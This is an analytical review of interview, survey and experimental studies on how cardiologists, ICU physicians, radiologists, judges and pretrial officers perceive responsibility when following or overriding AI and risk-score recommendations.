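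*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine Dutch cardiologists and two cardiology trainees about an algorithm that uses routine health records to rule out coronary artery disease. Ten of the 11 said that the clinician should remain fully responsible. Some were uneasy about whether this was fair when the algorithm was neither fully transparent nor perfectly accurate. The interviews took place between September 2020 and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the participants were prospective users of the algorithm.

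One cardiologist made an exception for strict rules. He did not think the cardiologist would still be responsible if a directive required one action for a score above 6 and another for a score below 6. So in his view, a doctor's responsibility depends on being free to override the score.

The cardiologists generally treated overriding as part of the job. One said he would always overrule the system if he felt something was wrong, and four would accommodate patients who wanted further tests for reassurance. However, the algorithm is meant to show that a patient doesn't need a scan, so overriding it usually means ordering one, which is the cautious choice. Cardiologists might talk differently about overriding a system that recommended a scan, because they would then be sending home a patient whom the software had flagged.

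The British interview study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (2025) is broader but has less information about doctors. Its 40 participants all worked in one NHS trust and included AI developers and administrators. The paper gives the number of clinicians as 28 in one place and 20 in another, and its table of specialties lists only six doctors.

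Of the 40 participants, 28 said that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 said that accountability should be partly shared with developers or the institution, so at least 11 held both views. These views are compatible if "primary" doesn't mean "sole", but a survey that made people choose between the clinician and the developer would have hidden the overlap. The paper doesn't break these answers down by profession, so we can't tell what the six doctors thought.

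Two comments from the British study bear more closely on how following advice might feel. A senior nurse, speaking about ownership of the decision, said that if she didn't check a serious AI warning against her own judgment, she would feel that she was "just blindly following an algorithm". A junior doctor worried that patients might blame him and not the system if the AI wrongly recommended invasive tests, but he could have expected that blame whether or not he felt responsible.

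### Three claims that sound alike

When doctors talk about responsibility, they may mean a duty that comes with the job ("I am responsible"), a feeling ("I feel responsible") or a view about who should face the legal consequences ("I should be the one held liable"). The table sorts the main interview answers by type of claim.

| What people said | Who said it | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
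| A doctor cannot delegate responsibility to AI | 11 of 17 German trainees, 2026 | "I am responsible" |
| The clinician should remain fully responsible | 10 of 11 Dutch cardiology clinicians, 2020–21 | A view about who ought to answer for the decision |
| An outside perspective makes decisions feel easier | German trainees, 2026 | A feeling, but of relief |
| Doctors will find it hard to feel as responsible | One of ten colorectal cancer physicians, 2023–24 | A prediction about "I feel responsible" |
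| Clinicians should bear primary responsibility | 28 of 40 British hospital staff, published 2025 | A view about who ought to answer, close to "should be held liable" |

Hardly any of these statements directly reports feeling responsible, and none describes that feeling after a particular decision. Summaries can hide this. The abstract of the British study says that clinicians "felt ultimately liable" for patient outcomes, but the 70 percent figure in its results refers to participants who thought clinicians should bear responsibility. The abstract therefore presents a view about who should be responsible as a feeling of being liable.

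In a pilot study for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, some doctors argued that physicians should remain responsible because they are legally accountable. This argument is weak if it depends only on current law, because a new liability rule could make physicians no longer accountable.

Expecting to be held liable is also different from thinking that one should be. One physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. The physician was assigning blame for following advice, but in an imagined case.

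The way a study frames responsibility can also influence participants' answers. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* acknowledges that its participants may have placed responsibility with the physician partly because of the study's framing. Agreement across several interview studies is therefore weak evidence of how responsible physicians feel.

### Physicians who changed their minds about treatment

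A PubMed search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which the same physicians rated their responsibility both after following a recommendation and after overriding one, though such a study may exist elsewhere. Two experiments that come fairly close recorded what physicians chose when AI advice contradicted them, and in one, the physicians also reported whether the advice had made a difference.

In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (2025), Ryan, Yang and colleagues tested 420 American family doctors and internists between May and December 2023. They had invited a random sample of 10,000, so the response rate was low. The physicians read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or ADHD.

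The case unfolded in three stages, with a random draw at each:

1. The physicians read about one of the two sets of symptoms. They rated how far they agreed that the patient was a good candidate for an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, or for a formal ADHD assessment.
2. They read a short or long description of a fictional AI tool.
3. The tool recommended treatment or advised against it, with "treatment" meaning either the prescription or the referral. The physicians then made a final decision and said whether they would have decided differently without AI.

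The advice affected the physicians' decisions, but the type of case and the length of the description did not. Ryan and colleagues report percentages rather than counts, so the numbers of physicians below are calculated from those percentages and their confidence intervals.

| First opinion | AI advice | Physicians | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
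| Against treatment | Treat | 30 | 20 (67%) | 8 (27%) |
| Against treatment | Don't treat | 33 | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) |
| For treatment | Don't treat | 181 | 39 (22%) | 48 (27%) |
| For treatment | Treat | 176 | 8 (5%) | 12 (7%) |

In the top row, two-thirds of the physicians who were against treatment changed their minds when the AI recommended it, but only about a quarter said they would have decided differently without it. At least 12 of the 20 who switched must therefore have claimed that they would have treated the patient anyway. Ryan and colleagues suggest that these physicians were less aware of the AI's influence or less willing to admit it, perhaps because they worried about liability.

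The rest of the table makes this explanation less certain. In the second row, six of 33 physicians switched to treatment even though the AI had agreed with their first opinion. Some may have had second thoughts, or switched because they first rated the patient's suitability and then had to make a yes-or-no decision. If the same share of the 30 physicians in the top row would have switched without the AI's advice, the advice accounts for about 15 of the 20 changes. That is still more than the eight who acknowledged its influence, but the gap is narrower and the numbers are small.

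Physicians also showed no general tendency to deny the AI's influence. In the third row, more physicians said the AI had made a difference than changed their decision. Across the whole sample, 73 physicians changed their decision and 70 said they would have decided differently without AI, although these weren't necessarily the same people. The evidence that physicians overlook or conceal the AI's influence comes from one group of 30.

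Physicians' answers about deciding without AI describe how much they believe it influenced them, whereas their changes of decision are behaviour. That belief is closer to decision ownership than to felt responsibility, which the experiment didn't measure. It is still relevant to whether following advice makes doctors feel less responsible, a possibility Liu and Wu discuss in introducing their responsibility-allocation trial. A physician who believes she would have made the same decision alone has little reason to feel that the AI shares responsibility for it, even if its advice changed her mind.

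This suggests that doctors might feel less responsible only when they notice that they are relying on the advice. The German trainees who described relief had asked for help, so they knew they had received it. The two studies are too different to confirm the idea, but an experiment could test it by asking physicians how much the AI influenced them and how responsible they feel.

In their final decisions, physicians overrode the advice not to treat in 148 of 214 cases (69 percent) and the advice to treat in 18 of 206 (9 percent), mainly because 357 of the 420 favoured treatment from the start.

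Of the physicians who initially favoured treatment, 78 percent stuck with it when the AI advised against it, but only a third of those who initially opposed treatment held out when the AI recommended it. Ryan and colleagues think physicians may feel more exposed when they decline an action that a system has explicitly recommended.

That is plausible, and it fits the cardiologists' readiness to order a scan that an algorithm had classified as unnecessary. However, the recommendation to treat also came with higher certainty than the recommendation not to treat, so the physicians may have just given more weight to the more certain recommendation.

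### Intensive care physicians who stopped unsafe advice

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) observed 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. The simulation let them study bedside behavior, which a written case can't show. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI recommendation, and then chose the doses again.

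The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Of the 228 trials, 152 had safe advice and 76 had unsafe advice (an extreme underdose or overdose). At the end of each trial, the physicians said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question matters because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop.

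Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice as 92 percent, but this includes those who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the treatment. Asking for help would probably have prevented the harm, but it isn't the same as overriding the recommendation.

The simulation included twice as many safe recommendations as unsafe ones, so about 44 of the roughly 107 recommendations that physicians stopped were safe. Many of those 44 decisions may have been reasonable, since nobody knows the ideal doses for an individual patient with sepsis. But they show that an override does not always prevent an unsafe dose. A physician who prevented an overdose might feel very differently from one who rejected good advice, and the simulation did not measure how responsible physicians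 felt after either kind of override.

Almost all of its outcomes were behaviour or stated intentions, including doses, decisions to stop treatment and requests for help. The physicians also rated their confidence and their agreement with the AI, but neither rating measures how responsible they felt. A physician may be unsure of a dose and still feel fully responsible for it, and may even ask for help for that reason.

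Festor and colleagues also tracked physicians' eye movements. The 19 physicians with usable recordings fixated on unsafe recommendations 37 percent more often than on safe ones, but they did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they may have recognised an extreme recommendation without looking again. The result therefore does not show that they felt little responsibility for checking the advice.

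Physicians with less than five years in intensive care asked for a second opinion in 70 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for more experienced colleagues. The two groups were about equally likely to stop unsafe advice. A senior colleague is the most obvious person for a junior hospital doctor to share a difficult decision with, and can also be held accountable for it. The German trainee who turned to AI because no senior physician was available could get a second opinion from it but could not share responsibility with it.

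Researchers could measure felt responsibility in a similar simulation by asking doctors about it after each patient. They would need to analyse requests for senior help separately, because calling a consultant may make a junior doctor feel less responsible regardless of the AI.

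## Radiologists under AI triage, second reading and stand-alone reading

The physicians in the treatment experiments always knew the details of a case before they accepted or rejected advice about it. Radiologists may not know them, because some AI workflows determine whether a radiologist reads an image at all. Surveys and interviews suggest that radiologists link responsibility closely to reading the image and signing the report, and that overriding an AI alert can feel legally risky even to a radiologist who doesn't believe it.

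### The three workflows

In AI triage, software analyses each new scan before a radiologist opens it and gives it a score or flag that determines what happens next. In an emergency department, a flagged scan may move to the top of the worklist. A radiologist still reads every scan and can reject any flag, so she loses control only over the order of her work.

Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2023), in *Anticipating artificial intelligence in mammography screening*, describe triage proposals in which a mammogram's risk score determines whether one or two radiologists read it. Under these proposals, software may also read low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, which amounts to stand-alone reading. Högberg and colleagues cite an estimate that such triage could reduce the workload by up to 63 percent.

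In second reading, a radiologist and an AI system both examine the same image. European guidelines recommend that two readers examine every screening mammogram. Without AI, two radiologists score each breast independently, and if their scores differ, a third decides (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia*). AI can replace one of the two readers or work alongside both. Outside screening, where a single radiologist often reads the scan, AI usually marks suspicious areas and the radiologist decides what to do about them.

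In stand-alone reading, AI issues the result and no radiologist reads the image. A radiologist may still help choose the software, set its cut-off or check a sample of its results. She can influence how the system reads images in general, but she makes no decision about the individual patient.

| Workflow | What the radiologist sees | What she signs | What she can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
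| Triage that reorders the worklist | Every scan, with flagged scans first | Every report | Any finding |
| Triage that removes low-risk images | Only the images that the software passes on | Reports on those images | Nothing about the removed images |
| Second reading | The image and the AI result | Her own assessment or the final report | Her finding, until she signs, though a third reader may overrule it |
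| Stand-alone reading | No image | Nothing, unless the hospital puts her name on the AI's reports | The system's settings and checks, if she has a say in them |

### The Swedish survey

Högberg and colleagues surveyed the Swedish Society of Breast Imaging in late 2021, and 47 of its 105 members replied. The radiologists rated how responsible several parties would be for the assessments, first when AI works in addition to radiologists and then when it reads alone. The table shows how many considered each party responsible to a high or somewhat high degree.

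| Party | AI in addition to radiologists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 31 (66%) | 6 (13%) |
| AI system | 18 (38%) | 23 (49%) |

Ratings of the healthcare provider and the developer also rose when AI read alone, but Högberg and colleagues don't give the percentages in their text.

At least 25 of the 47 respondents must have stopped rating the radiologist as highly responsible when the AI read alone. It is less clear who or what they held responsible instead. The number who rated the AI system as highly responsible rose by only five overall, which would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance even if nobody had moved in the other direction. Another 14 were uncertain whether the system would be responsible. One respondent called this "the most difficult part" and thought that healthcare should probably take responsibility, but that the AI system and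 its developer should really be accountable.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by holding an AI system responsible, because software can't explain itself to a hospital review or pay a claim. They may have meant that the system would have caused the error, or been thinking of the company that made the system.

In a random sample of only 47 people, the 66 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 78 percent, and the 13 percent from 6 to 25 percent. These ranges are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Non-response is a more serious problem, because 58 members didn't reply and those with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. Of the 47 who replied, 37 had little or no experience of using AI in breast radiology, so most were judging a largely hypothetical arrangement.

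The size of the drop is less surprising given that the survey changed the radiologist's job as well as the AI's role. The radiologist examines the mammogram when AI is an addition, but at most oversees the system when AI is used alone. Respondents were also rating "the radiologist" in general, not themselves.

When asked how they would prefer to use AI, 21 respondents chose to have it replace one of the two readers, and 14 wanted it in addition to both. Six preferred triage, two preferred stand-alone reading and four wanted no AI. Högberg and colleagues suggest that few chose stand-alone reading because physicians are unwilling to give up responsibility for medical decisions. That may be part of the explanation, but some respondents also doubted that AI was good enough, and others worried that radiologists would forget what a normal breast looks like if they stopped reading normal mammograms.

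Högberg and colleagues report no separate responsibility ratings for AI that replaces one of two readers, the most popular option in the survey. The remaining radiologist would still read every image, but no human colleague would independently read the same one. It is unclear whether she would feel more responsible because she is the only human reader, or less responsible because the AI agreed with her.

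### What the European surveys asked

The European Society of Radiology's survey doesn't mention sharing legal responsibility with the manufacturer. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) nevertheless cites the society for a finding that 41 percent of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an adverse AI outcome, while 41 percent favoured sharing it between the radiologist and the manufacturer.

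Codari, Melazzini and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*, emailed about 24,000 members of the society in November 2018 and received 675 complete responses. They asked who would take legal responsibility for AI output in the next five to ten years, and respondents had to choose one answer. "Radiologists" and "shared responsibility" each received 277 votes, but the second option didn't specify who would share it. Another 69 people chose developers.

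Later descriptions of the result fill in the missing detail. In their abstract, Codari and colleagues describe responsibility shared "with other professionals", and Jovanović and colleagues give developers and insurance companies as examples. The question also asked for a prediction about the law, but some of these descriptions report the answers as opinions about what should happen.

Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI on radiology*, asked the question again between January and March 2024, and 572 of about 28,000 members completed the survey.

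| Answer | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists will take legal responsibility | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Responsibility will be shared | 41.0% | 36.9% |
| Developers will take it | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Respondent already uses AI in clinical practice | 20.4% | 47.9% |

The share of respondents using AI more than doubled, but the answers about responsibility hardly changed, and chance could explain the small differences. Radiologists made up 94 percent of the first group of respondents but only 61 percent of the second, which included more trainees, as well as radiographers, who take the images. The overall figures could therefore hide a change among radiologists. In both years, fewer than 3 percent of the members contacted completed the survey.

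The European result is also a poor benchmark for the Swedish one, because the Swedish radiologists rated each party separately, while the European respondents could choose only one answer. That difference in question format could explain the entire gap between 66 and 41 percent. Högberg and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2018 survey when they conclude that their respondents saw radiologists as somewhat more responsible than earlier research had found.

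### Responsibility and the signature

Interviews give a better idea of why radiologists' answers depend on the workflow. For *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (2025), Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson interviewed 22 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Eight were radiologists and eight were radiation oncologists or medical physicists. Most of the 22 had helped to govern AI in a hospital or professional society.

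They usually identified the responsible person by what that person had done, such as signing the report, acting on it or making a decision with the tool. Some based this on legal liability, and others on professional norms or duties to patients. Some also pointed out that vendors were unwilling to take responsibility. The vendors' unwillingness explains why clinicians may end up with the responsibility, but it doesn't show that they should.

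Stand-alone reading removes signing and deciding, the two acts that may make a radiologist responsible. Even interviewees who had confidently said that the clinician has final responsibility thought this would be less straightforward if AI worked more autonomously. A few American radiologists said they would have to look to the car industry to see how the law might treat such cases.

*From resistance to reliance* reports interviews with 18 radiologists. When asked about a hypothetical AI-related error, nine were willing to take full responsibility themselves and four were uncertain. Another four thought that developers or producers should be accountable, particularly where AI operates without human supervision.

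A radiologist's signature can also express ownership of a decision. Jovanović and colleagues held focus groups with nine radiology specialists and seven trainees in Serbia in July 2024. One specialist said, "I wouldn't sign the AI results. I would always listen to myself." The specialist would happily run a scan through AI to see whether it agreed with their own reading. For this radiologist, signing the AI's result would misrepresent whose judgment it was.

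### Alerts that are hard to dismiss

Using AI as a second reader can feel risky to radiologists, even though they make the final decision. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 American radiologists who read scans remotely for a national network. Software marked possible bleeds on head scans, and the radiologist remained responsible for the final interpretation.

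Only two of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, but 21 (32 percent) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it. At least 19 of those 21, then, felt vulnerable without saying they trusted the AI in a disagreement. They seem to have worried about how an override might look later if the patient turned out to have a bleed, and not just that the AI was probably right.

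False alarms were common enough to make this a regular problem. Only 12 respondents thought they were rare enough to be acceptable, and 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. Del Gaizo and colleagues didn't ask the radiologists how responsible they felt, and they don't report how many people they invited. The results are still useful because the respondents had access to the software in their daily work.

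Some respondents also complained that the AI result arrived too late to be useful. Medico-legal worries included results that appeared after the radiologist had signed the report, and one respondent wrote that the software could "frame" them. A result that arrives after signing could be used as evidence against the radiologist even though it came too late to inform the decision.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) show in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* that radiologists can follow the same kind of alert for different reasons. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each reader saw every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. When using AI, they had to look at its marks before the original images. Half of the scans had at least one false alarm.

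For the false alarms, the table shows how often readers recommended another MRI scan or an angiogram, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries through a catheter. Each group of three readers made 30 such judgments with AI and 30 without it.

| Readers | Follow-up without AI | Follow-up with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees with up to a year in neuroradiology | 10 | 22 |
| Certified radiologists | 11 | 12 |
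| Certified neuroradiologists | 11 | 9 |

The trainees also became more suspicious of an aneurysm, so the AI seems to have at least partly persuaded them. The more experienced readers' recommendations barely changed. Yet two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a positive AI finding because of possible legal consequences, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues attribute such comments to some of the more experienced readers, who were talking about what they might do in practice.

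These comments are consistent with the experiment, because nobody could sue a reader over an anonymised test scan. An experiment like this can show whether AI persuades radiologists, but it is likely to miss follow-up scans they order to protect themselves. The distinction matters for decision ownership, because a neuroradiologist who orders a scan despite seeing no aneurysm is acting against her own judgment, unlike a trainee who now suspects one.

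Unnecessary follow-up could be common. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2 percent of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine positive findings from a typical AI system would be real.

Readers in the aneurysm study, particularly the inexperienced ones, also found it reassuring to have software double-check their findings. Many showed little concern that it might miss something, but some warned that AI could make readers complacent. In the teleradiology survey, only four of 65 respondents admitted to examining a scan less thoroughly after a negative AI result, though the true number may be higher.

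Other doctors can add to the pressure. One aneurysm reader said positive AI findings unsettle referring doctors, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with the AI. A British radiologist interviewed by Ganesh and colleagues had heard of a case in which AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist found none. The treating physician had seen the AI result and insisted that the radiologist call a neuroradiologist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm there was no bleed. The radiologist could still decide what the report said, but the AI's flag gave a colleague grounds to demand an explanation.

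Some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with the AI, according to Parikh and Lexa, who don't say how many. They add that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. A written explanation might protect a radiologist if someone later questions her decision. Radiologists have some reason to want that protection, since mock jurors judged a radiologist more harshly when AI had found the bleed she missed. But writing an explanation makes overriding the AI more work than agreeing with it.

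### Images that no radiologist reads

When AI triage removes low-risk images, the radiologist may have to answer for a cancer she had no chance to see. The Serbian radiologists were open to using AI for triage but hardly discussed who would be responsible for the cases it removed. This is weak evidence of their views, because the discussion guide that Jovanović and colleagues describe had no section on responsibility. They cite an Australian survey in which most radiologists said they would be uncomfortable taking responsibility for the use of AI in triage.

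A radiologist who doesn't read the image could still be responsible for checking that the system works. But the people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who should monitor an AI system's performance over time. Some thought individual departments should do it, while others preferred the National Health Service or an independent body. One American radiologist said their hospital relied on vendors to report performance because it lacked the resources to do anything else. A British clinical scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring in detail until people had agreed who was responsible for it.

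This could leave nobody feeling responsible for a missed cancer. The radiologist didn't read the mammogram, and the hospital may have assumed that the vendor was checking the software. The Swedish ratings are consistent with this, since the radiologist's responsibility fell sharply while the AI system's rose only a little. But without the figures for the provider and the developer, we can't tell whether respondents thought the rest passed to them.

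The Swedish and European surveys didn't focus on services where AI already reports normal chest X-rays or replaces a mammography reader, so they can't show how responsible radiologists feel once the arrangement is routine. A hospital with such a service could find out by asking its radiologists how responsible they would feel for three missed cancers: one in an image they read alone, one in an image both they and the AI read, and one in an image only the AI read. It should also record whose name was on each report and whether a radiologist could have reopened the case, because a low rating for the third cancer could come from not having read the image, not having signed the report or being unable to correct it.

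## Judges and pretrial officers who receive risk scores

Unlike radiologists, who usually look at the scan themselves, judges at bail hearings have a few minutes, a police report and often a risk score that somebody else prepared. In interviews, judges still describe the decision as theirs, while some of the officers who prepare the scores take care to show that the recommendation isn't theirs. Researchers have mostly asked both groups how they use scores, not how responsible they feel, so the evidence on responsibility comes from what judges and officers say about discretion, justification and blame.

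### How a score reaches the judge

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, reports that these hearings most often last about five minutes. The score usually comes from a pretrial officer, whose agency interviews defendants, reports to the court and supervises people on release. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, describes the process in Virginia:

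1. The officer collects criminal records and interviews the defendant in jail.
2. The officer enters the risk factors, each worth a number of points, and the total gives a risk level.
3. A grid combines the risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation to release or detain.
4. The officer can override the recommendation by giving the court a written justification. State guidelines tell officers not to do this in more than 15 percent of cases.
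5. The judge receives the report and decides.

A pretrial officer and a judge can both override the same recommendation, but only the judge does so publicly, in open court.

Pretrial officers can also influence the score. One Virginia officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, but a colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and didn't count odd jobs. Another officer admitted that when a defendant was close to the line between two recommendations, they would go back to the answers on employment and drug use and "play with it" to see whether a change affected the result. The officer sometimes let the change stand.

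Dozens of American jurisdictions use a different pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which doesn't require an interview with the defendant. Officers complete it from records, using the defendant's age and eight factors about past and current charges, according to *The Intuitive-Override Model* by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues. When the researchers did their interviews, the tool's accompanying guidelines could recommend detention, but later guidelines don't.

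Other tools advise judges at sentencing. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) studied one that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020. It adds up points for factors such as age and prior convictions. The judge never sees the score, because the state's Sentencing Commission removed it after years of public criticism. If the risk is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form contains "Additional Information", which means that the judge should consider ordering a pre-sentence report on the defendant. If the risk is in between, the box contains "NA".

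*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) examines a Virginia tool for drug and property offenders who would otherwise go to prison or jail. If an offender scores below a cut-off, the tool recommends an alternative, such as supervised probation or drug treatment.

| Tool | Who prepares it | What the judge sees | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia pretrial tool | Pretrial officer, from records and an interview | Risk factors, the recommendation and any override by the officer | The officer, with written reasons, and then the judge |
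| Public Safety Assessment | Pretrial officer, from records | Scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for new crime, a flag for violence, and a recommendation | The judge |
| Pennsylvania sentencing tool | Software, automatically | "Additional Information" or "NA" | The judge |
| Virginia sentencing tool | Often the prosecutor | A worksheet showing whether the score is low enough for an alternative sentence | The judge, without giving reasons |

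### Recommendations that judges didn't notice

Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties, along with probation officers and Sentencing Commission staff. (She reports a total of 23 people, but her breakdown adds up to 22.) Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report.

Some judges didn't know the recommendation was there. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form, and one, who didn't believe their county used such a tool, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Others knew about it but thought it was useless. They already had habits about when to order pre-sentence reports, and nearly half of the judges didn't find the reports helpful.

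A judge who hasn't seen a recommendation can't have decided against it, and the recommendation gives her no reason to feel more or less responsible for the sentence. A researcher who only counted overrides would still record one every time the box showed "Additional Information" and the judge ordered no report, whether or not she had seen it.

When the judges talked about ownership, they mostly talked about risk scores in general. One said they had "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Another thought the court wouldn't need a judge if a computer program settled everything. A third refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks, waiting for a report, "because some computer program said so". The third comment is the closest to felt responsibility because it concerns the decision's effect on a person.

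Pruss argues that the judges ignored the tool mainly because of its weakened design, local habits and poor training, though these comments suggest that they were protecting their discretion. Most of the judges followed sentencing guidelines, which also limit discretion, and a small majority supported using risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. Her explanation of why judges didn't use this tool is convincing, but it leaves open whether they would feel less responsible for their sentences if they had a recommendation they couldn't miss.

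The sample probably makes judges look better informed than they are. Pruss approached 86 judges, and some declined to take part because they knew nothing about the tool.

### Whose decision judges say it is

Judges who like risk scores also insist that the decision is theirs. DeMichele and colleagues interviewed an unreported number of judges in three cities that adopted the Public Safety Assessment early. All the judges found some value in it. One said that "judges are the definitive answer" and warned colleagues not to rely too heavily on "a piece of paper".

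The most enthusiastic judges said the tool tended to confirm what they had already decided. They thought it would be more useful to younger and less experienced colleagues, and Pruss often heard the same in Pennsylvania. A judge who believes this can follow every recommendation and still feel that each decision is entirely her own. But she may be wrong about the tool's influence, as some physicians in Ryan and colleagues' treatment experiment seem to have been.

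DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could make judges stop and question their hunches. The "override" in their title refers to overriding those hunches, not the recommendation. But the judges mostly described using their experience to check the score. For example, they would consider overriding it in a domestic violence case if the victim was afraid of the defendant.

One judge found it hard to accept releasing someone charged with burglary even when data from a million cases indicated that the person wasn't a risk. The score might have been right, but a judge who follows the recommendation in a case like that might feel answerable for the release without feeling much ownership of it.

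Garrett and Monahan sent a survey to all 161 of Virginia's circuit court judges, and 85 replied between November 2017 and January 2018. About half said they relied equally on the sentencing tool and their own experience, and about a third said they relied mainly on experience. One judge, who paid little attention to the risk worksheets, added, "I also don't go to psychics."

These answers concern decision ownership more than felt responsibility. The survey also asked about accountability, in particular whether judges should have to give a written reason when they deny an alternative sentence to a low-risk offender. Two-thirds opposed this requirement, although six in ten thought it would lead to more alternative sentences.

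Several judges objected to the extra work, and one estimated that each explanation would take three to ten minutes. This objection looks weak given Garrett and Monahan's sentencing data. In the 2016 fiscal year, 1,963 offenders whom the tool classed as low-risk did not receive an alternative sentence, or about 12 per judge. Even at ten minutes each, the explanations would take the average judge about two hours a year. Some courts are busier than others, but workload is unlikely to be the whole reason for the objection, and judges who feel strongly that a decision is theirs may still not want to explain it.

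None of these studies covered generative AI. Judges who receive a risk score must still supply the reasons for their decision, but a chatbot can draft those reasons too, so judges may feel less ownership of a ruling written with its help.

### Citing the score in court

Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. The judges used scores selectively, relying on them when short of time and setting them aside when they thought a score had missed something important about the case. A judge whom Esthappan calls Miller trusted the tool more than a judge's gut feeling when the defendant was likely to go free anyway. For other cases, Miller said "Keep your hands on the wheel", comparing the tool to a self-driving car.

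The judges also used scores to explain their decisions in public. In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by announcing that the day's decisions were "guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". When judges went against a score, they said they were doing so "despite" it and gave a brief reason. Judge Hall admitted that the score is sometimes "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do".

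Esthappan infers that judges can "effectively shift accountability for case outcomes to the tool" by deciding in line with a score. Hall's remark supports a narrower claim, because he was describing how he explains a decision to a victim and didn't say he felt less responsible for it. He may want a justification because he feels he has to answer to the victim. The interviews also don't show whether victims or the public accept the explanation and blame the judge less.

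Esthappan also concludes that judges used scores to legitimize punitive decisions, but two of the most detailed examples don't fit this well. Judge Hall cited the score to support leniency, setting bond for a defendant whom the victim wanted locked up. Judge Garcia detained a man despite his low score because his gun had an extended magazine. Both decisions fit another of Esthappan's observations, that judges risk political damage if they release someone despite a high score and the person is rearrested, but not if they are harsher than the score suggests.

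Judge Jones expressed feeling most directly, describing a "worst nightmare" of releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurts somebody. When such stories appear in the news, Jones thinks, "that could have been any of us." Jones didn't say whether a low risk score would make such an outcome easier to bear, which researchers studying felt responsibility would need to ask.

### Whether confident judges override well

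In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse when they overrode a bail algorithm than they would have done by following it. The other 10 percent did better. The comparison relied partly on estimates for the defendants whom judges had detained.

Some judges have a favorable view of their own decisions. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues, without offering evidence, that judges are right about 50 percent of the time, the tool about 60 percent, and the two together about 80 percent. Garrett and Monahan describe a small survey in which many judges believed their judgment was more accurate than a risk tool at sentencing. Seven of the judges Pruss interviewed thought their sentencing was better than other judges'.

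No study here measured both a judge's sense of ownership and the accuracy of her overrides, so we don't know whether the two are related. But if confidence is common and good overrides are rare, confidence can't be a reliable sign of skill. For example, if half of all judges are confident in their overrides and 10 percent override well, only one in five confident judges overrides well, even if all the good ones are confident.

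A strong sense of responsibility could even make overrides worse. Esthappan cites another finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, that judges became more likely to override scores with harsher decisions after widely publicised events, such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime, even though the arrest gave them no information about the next defendant. A judge who dreads being responsible for a similar crime may be especially prone to this reaction, though the finding is about judges' decisions, not their feelings.

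An inaccurate override isn't always a bad decision, because the tools predict only some of what judges care about. A pretrial score may estimate the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, but a judge may also consider a frightened victim or the defendant's mental illness.

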